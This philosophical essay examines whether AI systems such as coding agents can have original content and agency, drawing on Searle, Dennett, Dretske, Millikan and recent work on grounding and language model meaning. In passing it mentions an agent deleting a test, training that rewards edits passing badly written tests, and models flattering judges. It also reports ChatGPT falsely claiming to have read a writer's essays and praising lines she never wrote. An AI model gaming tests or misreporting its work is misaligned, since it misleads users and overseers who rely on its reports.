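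The same point applies to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the program controls a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle follows his rules inside, knowing nothing about it. Searle is not guilty of the destruction, because he is not the agent who caused it. There may have been another agent, or only a dangerous machine. Likewise, the processor that performs a coding agent's calculations does not repair the date function. If anything in the machine repairs it, the larger system does, including the model, its record of the task and its tools.

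Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program shut up in a room understands nothing, but they propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then be causally connected to the things they are about. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He also points out that supporters of the robot reply concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols.

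Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for intentionality. But he thought Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between its symbols and the world, not that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so the robot reply was a proposal for a theory that did not yet exist.

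A coding agent has some such connections, since its edits change the project and test results affect what it does next. Searle could say that a test result only gives the agent more symbols. But light from a screen also reaches a programmer's brain only as electrical and chemical signals, and no single neuron understands them. If receiving signals in this form ruled out content, it would rule out human thought too. Searle avoids this result by saying that brains have the causal power to produce intentionality, but in 1980 he did not say what that power was.

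### Does original content require consciousness?

In later work, Searle connected original content with consciousness by holding that an intentional state must be at least potentially conscious. In 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the 1980 argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. That argument was about understanding, and someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

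Terry Horgan thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states with an intrinsic phenomenal character, a felt quality that is itself about something. On this view, known as phenomenal intentionality, experience gives a thought its content rather than merely accompanying a thought that already has content.

The best case for the view starts from how people know what they are thinking. Suppose the programmer thinks that the test has failed. An observer who knew only her brain states and their usual causes might wonder whether they represent a failed test or anything that looks like one on a screen. The programmer does not seem to face this problem, because she does not infer what she is thinking from her history or behaviour. Saul Kripke made a similar point in his 1982 discussion of Wittgenstein on following rules, where he called it bizarre to suppose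 that he lacks direct access to whether he means plus by "plus". If the programmer's experience already presents the test as having failed, we can explain why she needs no interpreter. We can also explain how words get their content from thoughts, which do not have to get it from anything else. Searle lacks this experience of understanding in the Chinese room.

However, being sure what one means does not show that experience fixes the meaning. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you say 12, but you had the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience fixes content, you misunderstood the question and gave the right answer by accident. It is at least as plausible that you understood the question and had a strange experience. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can deny that experience and understanding could differ in this way, but would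 need to argue for this.

Unconscious belief raises a more serious difficulty. Someone asleep can believe that Paris is the capital of France without having any experience that could give the belief its content. Searle can say that the belief is potentially conscious, but then it gets its content from its relation to a conscious thought that she is not having and may never have. A defender may accept this and add that the content comes from her own consciousness, not from other people.

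Accepting this weakens the argument against machine action. The driver who changes gear without thinking about it acts on beliefs that are not conscious at the time. If those beliefs have only derived content, her gear change doesn't count as an action under the rule that an agent's beliefs must have original content. To count it as one, a defender of the argument must instead require the content to come ultimately from the agent's own consciousness. Whether a coding agent could meet this requirement would depend on whether it is ever conscious, which the Chinese room thought experiment was not designed to settle.

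Larry Hauser goes further and suggests that Searle might understand Chinese in the room without being aware of it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but perhaps not always. It is hard to believe that Searle understands Chinese, since he could not use it to ask for a hamburger if he were hungry. Hauser is right, though, that Searle's sense of understanding nothing does not by itself prove that he understands nothing.

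### Dretske on meaning that makes a difference

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about computers, but for a different reason, which does not seem to require consciousness. In a 1985 address, "Machines and the Mental", he argued that people add by using adding machines, but the machines themselves do not add. Dretske said he lacked many specialised skills but nothing essential to being a rational agent, whereas even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked access to the meaning of the symbols they manipulated, which he considered essential.

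Dretske argued that if the meaning of a machine's symbols depends on our purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. A computer processes the number 29 in the same way whether a developer stored it as the length of February in a leap year or as a bus route number, so what the developer meant by it does not help explain what happens inside the computer.

The case against machine action needs an argument of this kind. A person's belief explains her action because of what she believes, and if the content of a machine's states is only derived, it seems unable to explain anything in the same way. But the argument could also rule out such explanations for people and animals, because neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals and would respond in the same way whatever those signals meant. Dretske therefore had to explain how meaning makes a difference to what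 people and animals do. His answer was that, through learning, an internal state can come to control behaviour because of what it indicates. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality in this way, although it could not have it when first created.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's main example against original intentionality is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. The detector is built to accept US quarters, and when someone inserts one, it goes into a state Dennett calls Q, which we might read as "a genuine US quarter is here now". Sometimes it also goes into Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight.

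Q means "US quarter" because the people who designed, built, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters, and this is why accepting the slug is a mistake. The laws of physics explain equally well why quarters and slugs of a certain kind put the detector into Q. Going by those laws alone, someone could say that Q means "a quarter or a slug of that kind is here", and then the detector would have made no mistake.

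Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. Mints in the United States struck some Panamanian quarter-balboas on the same metal blanks as US quarters. A person can tell the coins apart by their design, but standard vending machines cannot. In Panama, the detector goes into the same physical state when someone inserts a quarter-balboa, but that is now the right response, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but its state now means something different.

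It is less clear when the meaning changed. The detector may have served for ten years in the United States before it receives its first quarter-balboa. Dennett follows Ruth Millikan in saying that the answer depends on whether someone selected the detector for its ability to recognise these coins. Selection matters because it gives the detector a function, and without a function it cannot make a mistake. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for this purpose, the first acceptance is correct, because recognising quarter-balboas is already its function. If the machine arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, although the detector gains its new function as soon as someone recognises that it is useful and puts it to use.

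For Dennett, even selection does not settle every question about function. The franchise holder might be a fool, and people have to interpret his choice like any other event in the machine's history. Where more than one interpretation has good support, Dennett thinks no further fact makes one of them correct.

Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all this about a vending machine. Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett when he treats people the same way. He imagines that Jones, who knows horses, unknowingly travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. When Jones sees one, he may mistakenly believe that it is a horse, or he may have acquired a new, true belief about the local species. Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about which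 belief he has, if either, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks that Jones's case differs from the coin detector's only in complexity, and that if the evidence about Jones's behaviour, history and surroundings fits both interpretations, there may be no further fact about what he believes.

Dennett claims that all content comes from somewhere else, and that there is sometimes no fact about what a state means. McCarthy (1986) challenged the second claim in a letter to Dennett. He argued that a coded message much longer than its key almost never has two sensible solutions. He knew of two simple ciphers that did, but he thought such cases were rare, and he expected that any reasonably elaborate robot would have only one sensible interpretation.

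This is plausible for a coding agent. An interpretation on which its states are about bus timetables might fit one edit but would soon fail to fit the others. The same idea helps less with Jones, whose mind is as elaborate as anyone's and who still responds to both kinds of animal in the same way, though McCarthy might call that a minor detail. In any case, determinate content is not necessarily original, since a coded letter may have exactly one solution and still get its meaning from the person who wrote it.

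### A robot built to protect a sleeper

In Dennett's other thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself put into hibernation in a capsule that will wake you in 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for four hundred years, and you cannot count on your descendants to provide them. You could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it could not move if someone decided to build a road there. So you build a giant robot and install the capsule inside it.

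The robot must find energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans while you are unconscious. It may have to compete or ally with robots that protect other sleepers. Its projects could take a century, and some may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. To manage all this, it will need to monitor its own internal states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot does not really plan or decide anything, because you designed it for your own purposes.

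Dennett argues that human beings are in the same position as the robot. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection designed us to preserve our genes, just as you designed the robot to preserve you. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, but the robot's plans can also differ from yours. Dennett concludes that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality merely derived, then ours is merely derived too.

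Genes cannot think or plan, so Dennett more precisely identifies natural selection as the source of our intentionality. He says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. The meaning of the items on either list depends on their role in some larger scheme of purposes.

Someone who is certain that human thoughts have original content could instead use the comparison to challenge the objection to machines. If an origin in natural selection does not prevent our thoughts from having original content, an origin in engineering may not prevent the robot's states from having it.

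### Whether selection has anything to lend

In ordinary cases of derived intentionality, someone already has a thought with the relevant content. A person drawing a map thinks that a bridge crosses the river, and the mark on the map stands for the bridge because of that thought. You want the robot to protect you, and its goal comes from that desire. But natural selection does not want or think anything. Dennett accepts this and says the process involves no representation at all.

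"Derived" therefore seems to change its meaning partway through the argument. The map's content is derived because people who already have thoughts give it meaning, whereas human content is derived only in the sense that an earlier process explains how we came to have it. Searle could agree that evolution produced brains and that brains produce intentionality. He claimed that our thoughts do not get their meaning from another mind, and this is compatible with evolution because natural selection is not a mind.

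Dennett replies that natural selection is sensitive to reasons even though it does not represent them. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, and we would miss this pattern if we described only the physical events. He is even willing to say that if anything has original intentionality, in the sense that it does not derive from anything else, natural selection does. He thinks it is an advantage that the chain of derivation ends in something blind and mindless, because we then do not have to explain one mind by another.

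This is a reasonable account of how purposes could arise without a designer. But if selection, which has no thoughts, can produce states with content, that content is not derived from the content of anything else. Teleological theorists such as Millikan hold a similar view, and many of them would call the resulting content original. So the comparison with the robot does not show that human content is derived. It does weaken the claim that a designed system cannot have original content, since what matters may be how the system's states acquired their functions rather than whether someone intended the result.

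### Nanay's objections to the symmetry

The comparison also depends on what natural selection can explain. Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that human intentionality is derived in Dennett's sense only if natural selection at least partly explains it. Some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why organisms have the traits they have. Elliott Sober, for example, argues that selection eliminates organisms but does not create their traits.

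Suppose a mutation gives one of two siblings a useful trait. The other sibling dies young, and the survivor has a daughter who inherits the trait. According to Sober, mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and the death of her mother's sibling makes no difference. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay has also argued against Sober's position elsewhere, so here he argues only that Dennett relies on a controversial claim.

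Nanay's other objection would stand even if selection did help explain our traits. A fact isn't derived from everything that helps explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from that. When people say that a computer's intentionality is derived, they mean that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain what its states are for. Dennett therefore has to show that selection is sufficient to explain what our mental states are for.

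This kind of explanation is simple for a corkscrew. Someone designed corkscrews of this type to open bottles, so this one has that function. The parallel explanation for a heart is that selection favoured ancestral hearts for pumping blood, so this heart has the function of pumping blood. But this works only if the organ belongs to the same type as the ancestral hearts. Nanay considers three ways Dennett could explain what makes it the same type, and argues that none is acceptable.

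- **Function.** We could say that an organ is a heart if it has the function of pumping blood. But function is what Dennett is trying to explain, so this would be circular.
- **Form.** We could define hearts by their shape and structure. But a fish's heart differs greatly from a mammal's, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** We could say that two organs belong to the same type if copies of the same genes produced them. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related in this way, and they are organs of different types.

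A defender might count only descent from recent ancestors. Nanay replies that we would then have to say how recent. We group an eagle's eyes with those of the ancient amphibian, but not the eagle's wings with the amphibian's forelegs, because selection favoured the eyes for the same task throughout and the forelimbs for different tasks. What counts as recent therefore depends on function, so the explanation is still circular.

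A follower of Millikan could say that this circle is harmless. Whether selection favoured certain organs because they pumped blood is a historical matter that we can describe without using the word "function". We could then define a heart's function by its descent from those organs. This may justify talk of biological functions, but it makes the link between selection and function a matter of definition. Nanay could answer that this link still differs from the one between a designer's purpose and a corkscrew, whereas Dennett claimed that the two were exactly alike.

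Nanay's contrast also assumes that the programmer's work is enough to explain what a computer's states are for. That is reasonable for a program in which a developer has written a number to stand for the length of February. It is much less clear for a language model, whose developers choose a training procedure but do not decide what each internal state will do. Nanay acknowledges that some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, and he says his argument does not show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

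### The consequences for agency

If Searle is right that programs contribute no original content, and a coding agent has no other source of it, then the agent lacks the kind of beliefs and desires that action requires, according to the argument against machine action. It repairs a date function only in the sense in which an adding machine adds. We would have to credit the repair to the person using the agent, which is awkward when she did not know what was wrong and did not choose the edit. She may still have repaired the function with the agent, as she might open a tin with a tin opener. If the agent had deleted the test instead, the deletion would be harder to count as her action. On Searle's view, it might then be nobody's action, only a harmful event that several people had helped cause.

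If the phenomenal intentionality theory is right, an agent needs at least some conscious states for any of its states to have original content, meaning content not derived from others. Any account that makes original content a condition of agency must then make consciousness a condition too.

If Dennett is right, nobody's beliefs have original content. Anyone who requires original content for agency must then conclude that people never act, so it is more sensible to give up the requirement. The origin of a coding agent's states would then not prevent it from acting. But having derived content would not show that the agent does act, because the coin detector has derived content too, and nobody thinks the detector acts when it accepts a coin. Any difference in agency between the two would have to lie in how their internal states are organised and what those states do.

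A position between Searle's and Dennett's is also possible. Human thoughts may have original content even though natural selection and learning produced it. Agency could then still require original content, but the claim that no AI system meets this requirement would depend on whether training can do for machines what evolution and learning did for humans.

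## Whether training can give a machine content of its own

If evolution and learning gave human thoughts original content, training might do the same for a machine. That depends on what evolution and learning contributed. On teleological theories, such as the one applied to the frog, they contributed functions. An internal state is about something because its function is to carry information about that thing, and it has this function because carrying the information was useful in the past. These theories concern only where content comes from, not the form of a state or whether it is conscious.

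### Having a job and failing at it

Fred Dretske started from what he called indication. Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, because each reliably depends on what it indicates. Indication leaves no room for error, because smoke does not indicate fire if something else could be producing it. Beliefs can be false, so indication alone is not enough to explain them.

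In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that learning can turn a state that indicates something into one that represents it. Suppose a bird sees a monarch butterfly, which puts its visual system into a certain state. The bird eats the butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on, that state makes the bird turn away from whatever is in front of it. Learning has recruited the state to control this movement because the state indicated a monarch. In Dretske's view, this gives the state the function of indicating monarchs, and a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If the bird later turns away from a viceroy, a butterfly that looks like a monarch, the state has failed to perform this function, and the bird has misrepresented the viceroy as a monarch.

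The theory also explains how meaning can affect behaviour. Electrical and chemical signals in the bird's brain explain why it turned away at that moment, but not why its brain is now wired so that this state makes it turn away. It became wired that way because of what the state indicated when the bird was learning.

Jerry Fodor objected that a viceroy would have produced the same state during the learning period if one had flown past. The state therefore seems to have indicated "a monarch or a viceroy", in which case the bird makes no mistake when it responds to a viceroy. Dretske can answer that a monarch made the bird ill, so only the state's connection with monarchs explains why learning recruited it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the state's content depend on the consequences of the bird's response as well as on what the state indicated.

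Those consequences are central to Ruth Millikan's theory. She distinguishes the mechanism that produces a sign from the one that consumes it, meaning the one that uses it to do something. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving protects them only if there is danger, and selection preserved both the slapping and the diving because they sometimes protected beavers from real danger. The slap therefore means danger. Even if most slaps were false alarms, they would still mean danger, because diving can protect the beavers only when danger is present. So on Millikan's theory, unlike Dretske's, a sign can have a content that it has never reliably indicated.

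### A duplicate with no past

Both theories have an odd consequence for Swampman, Davidson's accidental duplicate from the swamp. Learning has not recruited any of Swampman's states, and selection has not preserved any of his mechanisms for what they do. Both theories therefore imply that his states have no functions and no content. When he smiles at one of Davidson's friends, he neither recognises her nor mistakes her for someone he knows.

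Dretske accepted this consequence and defended it with a similar case. Suppose a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his car, except that the pointer on the copy's fuel gauge does not move. If the pointer in his own car did not move, the gauge would be broken. But nobody made the copy's pointer to measure fuel, so it is not failing to do anything it is supposed to do.

The comparison is less convincing for a whole person. Swampman could sit down at Davidson's desk and finish his letter, and anyone predicting what he would do next would have to treat him as having Davidson's beliefs. If action requires original content, he does not act when he writes the letter, although his muscles move exactly as Davidson's would have, from the same physical causes. He might begin to act later that day, once he had learned something, but it is hard to believe that learning it would make him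 an agent.

Defenders of these theories can say that they are explaining real organisms, all of which have histories. This is a fair defence of using history to explain content, but Swampman still gives us a reason to doubt that agency depends entirely on history, since a system's current organisation also seems to matter. A trained network has a history, so we can ask what that history contributed without first settling the Swampman case.

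### What a loss does to a network

During training, a language model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions:

loss = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

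new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

Suppose some pattern of activation tends to occur when a passage is about a leap year. If this pattern makes "29" more probable after "February has", and "29" is usually right in such passages, training strengthens the connections from the pattern to that prediction. This is close to what Dretske calls recruitment, because the pattern comes to influence the output as a result of the information it carries. Training also builds the pattern, whereas the bird could see butterflies before it learned to avoid them. This difference should not matter, since evolution built the frog's visual system as well as its tongue.

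Training is less clearly a form of selection. Natural selection works on populations, in which some variants leave more descendants than others. A network in training usually exists in one version at a time, and the program calculates how to improve it instead of trying out rivals. Someone who thinks functions require competing variants could therefore deny that training creates functions. But much animal learning also seems to consist of gradual changes to connections in a single brain, and theorists of function usually want to count it as a source of functions. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the model makes several attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

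The remaining objection is that training only carries out the designers' purposes. The developers choose the data and the loss, much as the buyer of Dennett's coin detector chose it to recognise certain coins. But choosing what counts as success does not decide what each state is about. A handler who trains a dog to find explosives decides when it gets a treat, but she may not know which chemical it has learned to smell, and the content of the dog's state does not depend on what she thinks it is. Likewise, the developers of a language model want good predictions, but none of them decided that a particular pattern should track leap years.

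A critic could reply that the dog wants the treat, while nothing matters to the network. That may be a good reason to deny that the network has goals of its own, but it isn't obviously a reason to deny that its states carry information and have the function of doing so. It is harder to say what those states are about. If a pattern's only function is to help predict the next token, it may be about words rather than calendars.

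### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older AI systems, asking how a system that only manipulates symbols could connect them with things in the world. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You could look up one string of symbols and find others, but you would never find out what any of them stood for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They ask whether these vectors can have intrinsic meaning, which is roughly what others call original content.

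A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that training on text alone cannot give a machine content of its own. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending its own replies. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders may never notice. But the octopus has never encountered a coconut or learned that "coconut" stands for anything, so its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

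Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with the thing it is about, such as the word "dog" with dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with representations from perception or movement, such as an image of a dog.
- **Relational grounding** connects it with other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry".
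- **Communicative grounding** is the process by which two speakers make sure that they are using a word in the same way.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it with stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Connecting the word "dog" with an image does not help unless something connects the image with dogs, and the same is true of connecting it with other words, other speakers or a database. Words like "and" are the one partial exception, because their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that anyone has solved the problem.

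Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models easily meet the condition about information. People write about the world they live in, so the patterns in their writing depend on what it is like. The model's connection with the world is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. If relying on other people's words made content derived, many human beliefs would have only derived content.

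The condition on function is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to be a task about text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can help predict the next token by doing something else, such as keeping track of facts. They offer two arguments that training can give states such functions.

One argument appeals to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and developers then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, not just on which words usually go together. Training therefore preserves some internal states because they carry information about the world that helps produce accurate answers. Those states now have a function they can fail to perform, so a model that sometimes makes things up can still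 have states that represent the world.

The other argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière put forward more tentatively, is that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model content of its own. People can describe the same situation in so many ways that a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. For example, a network trained only to predict moves in Othello developed internal states that tracked the board and affected its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, because most text does not follow strict rules as a game does.

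Both arguments rely on history, so the Swampman problem arises for networks too. Suppose someone sets a network's weights at random and they happen to match a trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained copy's states would represent nothing, even though it would produce the same answers. Even brief further training could begin to give them content.

The robot SayCan uses a language model to break instructions down into simple actions, but its developers did not train the model further on whether those actions succeeded. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the body therefore adds nothing to what the model's states are about. This gives Searle some support against the robot reply, since putting a program in a robot is not enough by itself. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, if the robot's successes and failures also shape the program's internal states,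 those states can acquire new functions connected with physical things.

### Truth, approval and passing tests

Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if further training made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, because this training is fairly marginal and models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states have content, since some very simple organisms have states with content. They are right. If a theory ties content to function, we should expect content wherever the function appears, even if performance hardly changes.

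A more serious difficulty is that judges reward the answers they prefer, which may not be true. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that non-expert judges often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. A state that helps the model please such judges may have the function of tracking what people will approve of. In the example above, Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this difficulty by assuming the judges care only about accuracy.

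This makes it uncertain what the state's content is, but it doesn't show that the state has none, since people's approval is also part of the world outside the text. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content might be partly or wholly "alien", because training could lead it to track features of the world that do not match human concepts.

The case for content is simpler if developers train a coding agent by running tests on its edits and rewarding those that pass. The reward then depends on a fact about the project, whether the tests pass, and not on a judge's opinion. Training could give an internal state the function of indicating that the current code will fail, and the state would be wrong if the code passed. But the state may be about the test and not about whether the code gives correct dates, because training would also reward an incorrect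 edit that passed a badly written test.

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. Perhaps it does not differ much. If theories of function are right, simple devices may also have states with content, and some of that content may not depend on how anyone now interprets the device. In that case, original content is much more common than Searle thought, and it is weak evidence that a system is an agent.

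### Whether the outputs mean anything

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if a model's internal states have content, the sentences those states help to produce are meaningful too. Many philosophers discuss the sentences separately from the internal states. When a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a reader can ask whether the sentence is true without asking whether anything inside the chatbot represents Madrid.

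Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce mean nothing. In their view, words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and language models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Her listeners can see this, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that her statement is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language because any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless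 possible languages. In their view, a speaker's intentions and beliefs connect her words with the conventions of one of them.

The argument does not require speakers to think consciously about conventions. Their intentions can be implicit, and an implicit intention is just a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal explains why she said "bat", she had the required intention. The argument therefore depends heavily on what is inside a language model, because a model whose representation of Madrid explained its use of "Madrid" would seem to meet much of the same requirement.

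Some of their reasons for denying that models have such representations are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when the word first enters the model, but the model then recalculates the vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about cricket ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about the animal. They also say that a model is trained only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens. This assumes that an immediate task about text cannot give a model's states a further function, and Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that assumption.

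Their point about inconsistency is better. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of tokens, so it may give contradictory answers when asked the same question twice. If it says once that a train stops at a station and later that it does not, it is hard to attribute both answers to a stable belief about the train. But this counts against particular beliefs, and the argument is weaker where the model's answers stay the same.

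Others think a word's history is enough to give it meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him. Language models also get names from people who use those names to refer, so Mandelkern and Linzen think models' words can refer in the same way. Steffen Koch likewise appeals to the chains of use that connect a name with its bearer.

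Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, also required an intention. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor. To use it for the emperor, a speaker must intend to use it as others did. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention could be very slight, perhaps only an unconscious intention to be part of a linguistic community. Although nobody has clearly shown that models can have such an intention, Mandelkern and Linzen add that nobody has shown that they cannot.

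The relevant intentions might instead be the developers'. They designed the chatbot to produce English, so "Madrid" in its output might refer to Madrid derivatively, much as the place names on an automatically printed train ticket refer to places. This explains why the outputs are more than accidental marks, without crediting the machine with any intentions. However, the developers' general intention that the chatbot produce English does not determine whether "bat" in a particular sentence refers to the animal or the sports equipment.

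Stone and Stojnić think that meaning requires little and that a chatbot can produce meaningful language without a mind or intentions. What people's words mean can also differ from what they have in mind. If a programmer means February but types "March has 29 days", she has written a false sentence about March. Stone and Stojnić think language depends on social conventions and on the mechanical processes by which people produce it, and that their account of human language already applies to chatbots.

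They also argue that we can't explain what chatbots get wrong unless their words have meaning. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it had read every word, and it praised lines she had never written. If we call these statements false, we are treating them as having their ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such outputs only seem meaningful, and that people can still criticise what the outputs would mean if a person had written them. But it is simpler to say that ChatGPT's sentences were false.

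Grindrod accepts that language models' outputs are meaningful but denies that the models have mental states with content. He relies partly on Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who have dealt directly with the bearer of a name from those who only take up an existing practice of using it. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can talk about him by joining a practice that others began. A language model has absorbed much of the information associated with such names, so Grindrod thinks it can join the practice too. On his view, the meaning comes from an existing public language, which the model can use without having mental intentionality.

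Roman Krzanowski uses the example of copying hieroglyphs to argue against the idea that consciousness would supply whatever a model still lacks. A person who cannot read hieroglyphs can copy them while fully conscious and still not know what they mean. Searle in the Chinese room is also conscious, and he understands no Chinese. Someone who thinks that experience gives thoughts their content can accept both examples, because on that view the copyist lacks the particular experience of understanding. So the hieroglyph example shows only that being conscious is not enough. It also supports Grindrod's separation of public meaning from mental content, since the copied text may record a king's victory even if the copyist does not know this.

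### From meaningful text to action

The dispute about outputs has limited bearing on agency. Suppose a coding agent writes "the function ignores leap years" and then repairs the function. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentence is true, but it could be true even if no representation of leap years in the agent helped produce the edit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would not rule out agency, because many animals seem to act without producing meaningful sentences.

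A coding agent's notes and plans may also influence what it does next. A sentence it wrote at step 3 may help cause an edit at step 10, in which case the sentence is something like a memory as well as an output. Its ordinary English meaning is not enough to make it a belief-like state, because a note can have a clear meaning and no effect on the agent. Whether it is one depends on how the agent uses it. If training has shaped the model to use such notes because they carry information about the project, the notes have the kind of role that Dretske and Millikan describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, to a planning component or to the whole process over time.

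Even if the content belongs to the model's internal states, it's still unclear how much this would tell us about the agent. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière that it is hard to see what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding does matter to the argument against machine action, because it challenges the premise that no AI system has states with original content. But the argument also requires an agent to have beliefs and desires that cause what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them, and they think that states with this kind of content are unlikely to be enough for agency by themselves. A coding agent might have an internal state that represents a test as failing but no state that makes passing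 the test its goal.

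## Agency without a mental-state requirement

The argument against machine action starts from the premise that acting requires beliefs and desires. Some philosophers reject this premise and base agency on how a system regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Others count a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it will do. Neither approach requires any part of full intentionality, whether original content, propositional attitudes or consciousness. If either is right, a coding agent might repair a date function even if nothing inside it represents the test as failing.

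Tyler Burge takes the first approach in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Burge thinks it represents nothing, since it responds to chemicals and contact without perceiving objects. He still counts its swimming as action because the whole organism swims, by coordinating its parts. He doesn't count digestion as action because it is a process inside the organism rather than something the whole organism does.

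Burge's condition explains how a spider or a week-old infant can act, which is hard to explain on Davidson's view of belief. It is harder to apply to machines. A washing machine with an unbalanced load shakes as a whole, but it isn't acting. Burge could reply that the shaking doesn't help the machine function well. He thinks organisms have natural norms, which are standards of good functioning that apply to them whether or not anyone recognises them. A washing machine's standards seem to come from people who want clean clothes. So even this undemanding account has to consider where a system's standards come from.

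### Three conditions for a minimal agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started from an idea they thought most definitions of agency share: a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this idea and held that the three together are necessary and sufficient for agency.

1. **Individuality.** The system defines its own identity and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
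2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the active source of what it does in its environment.
3. **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity in relation to norms of its own.

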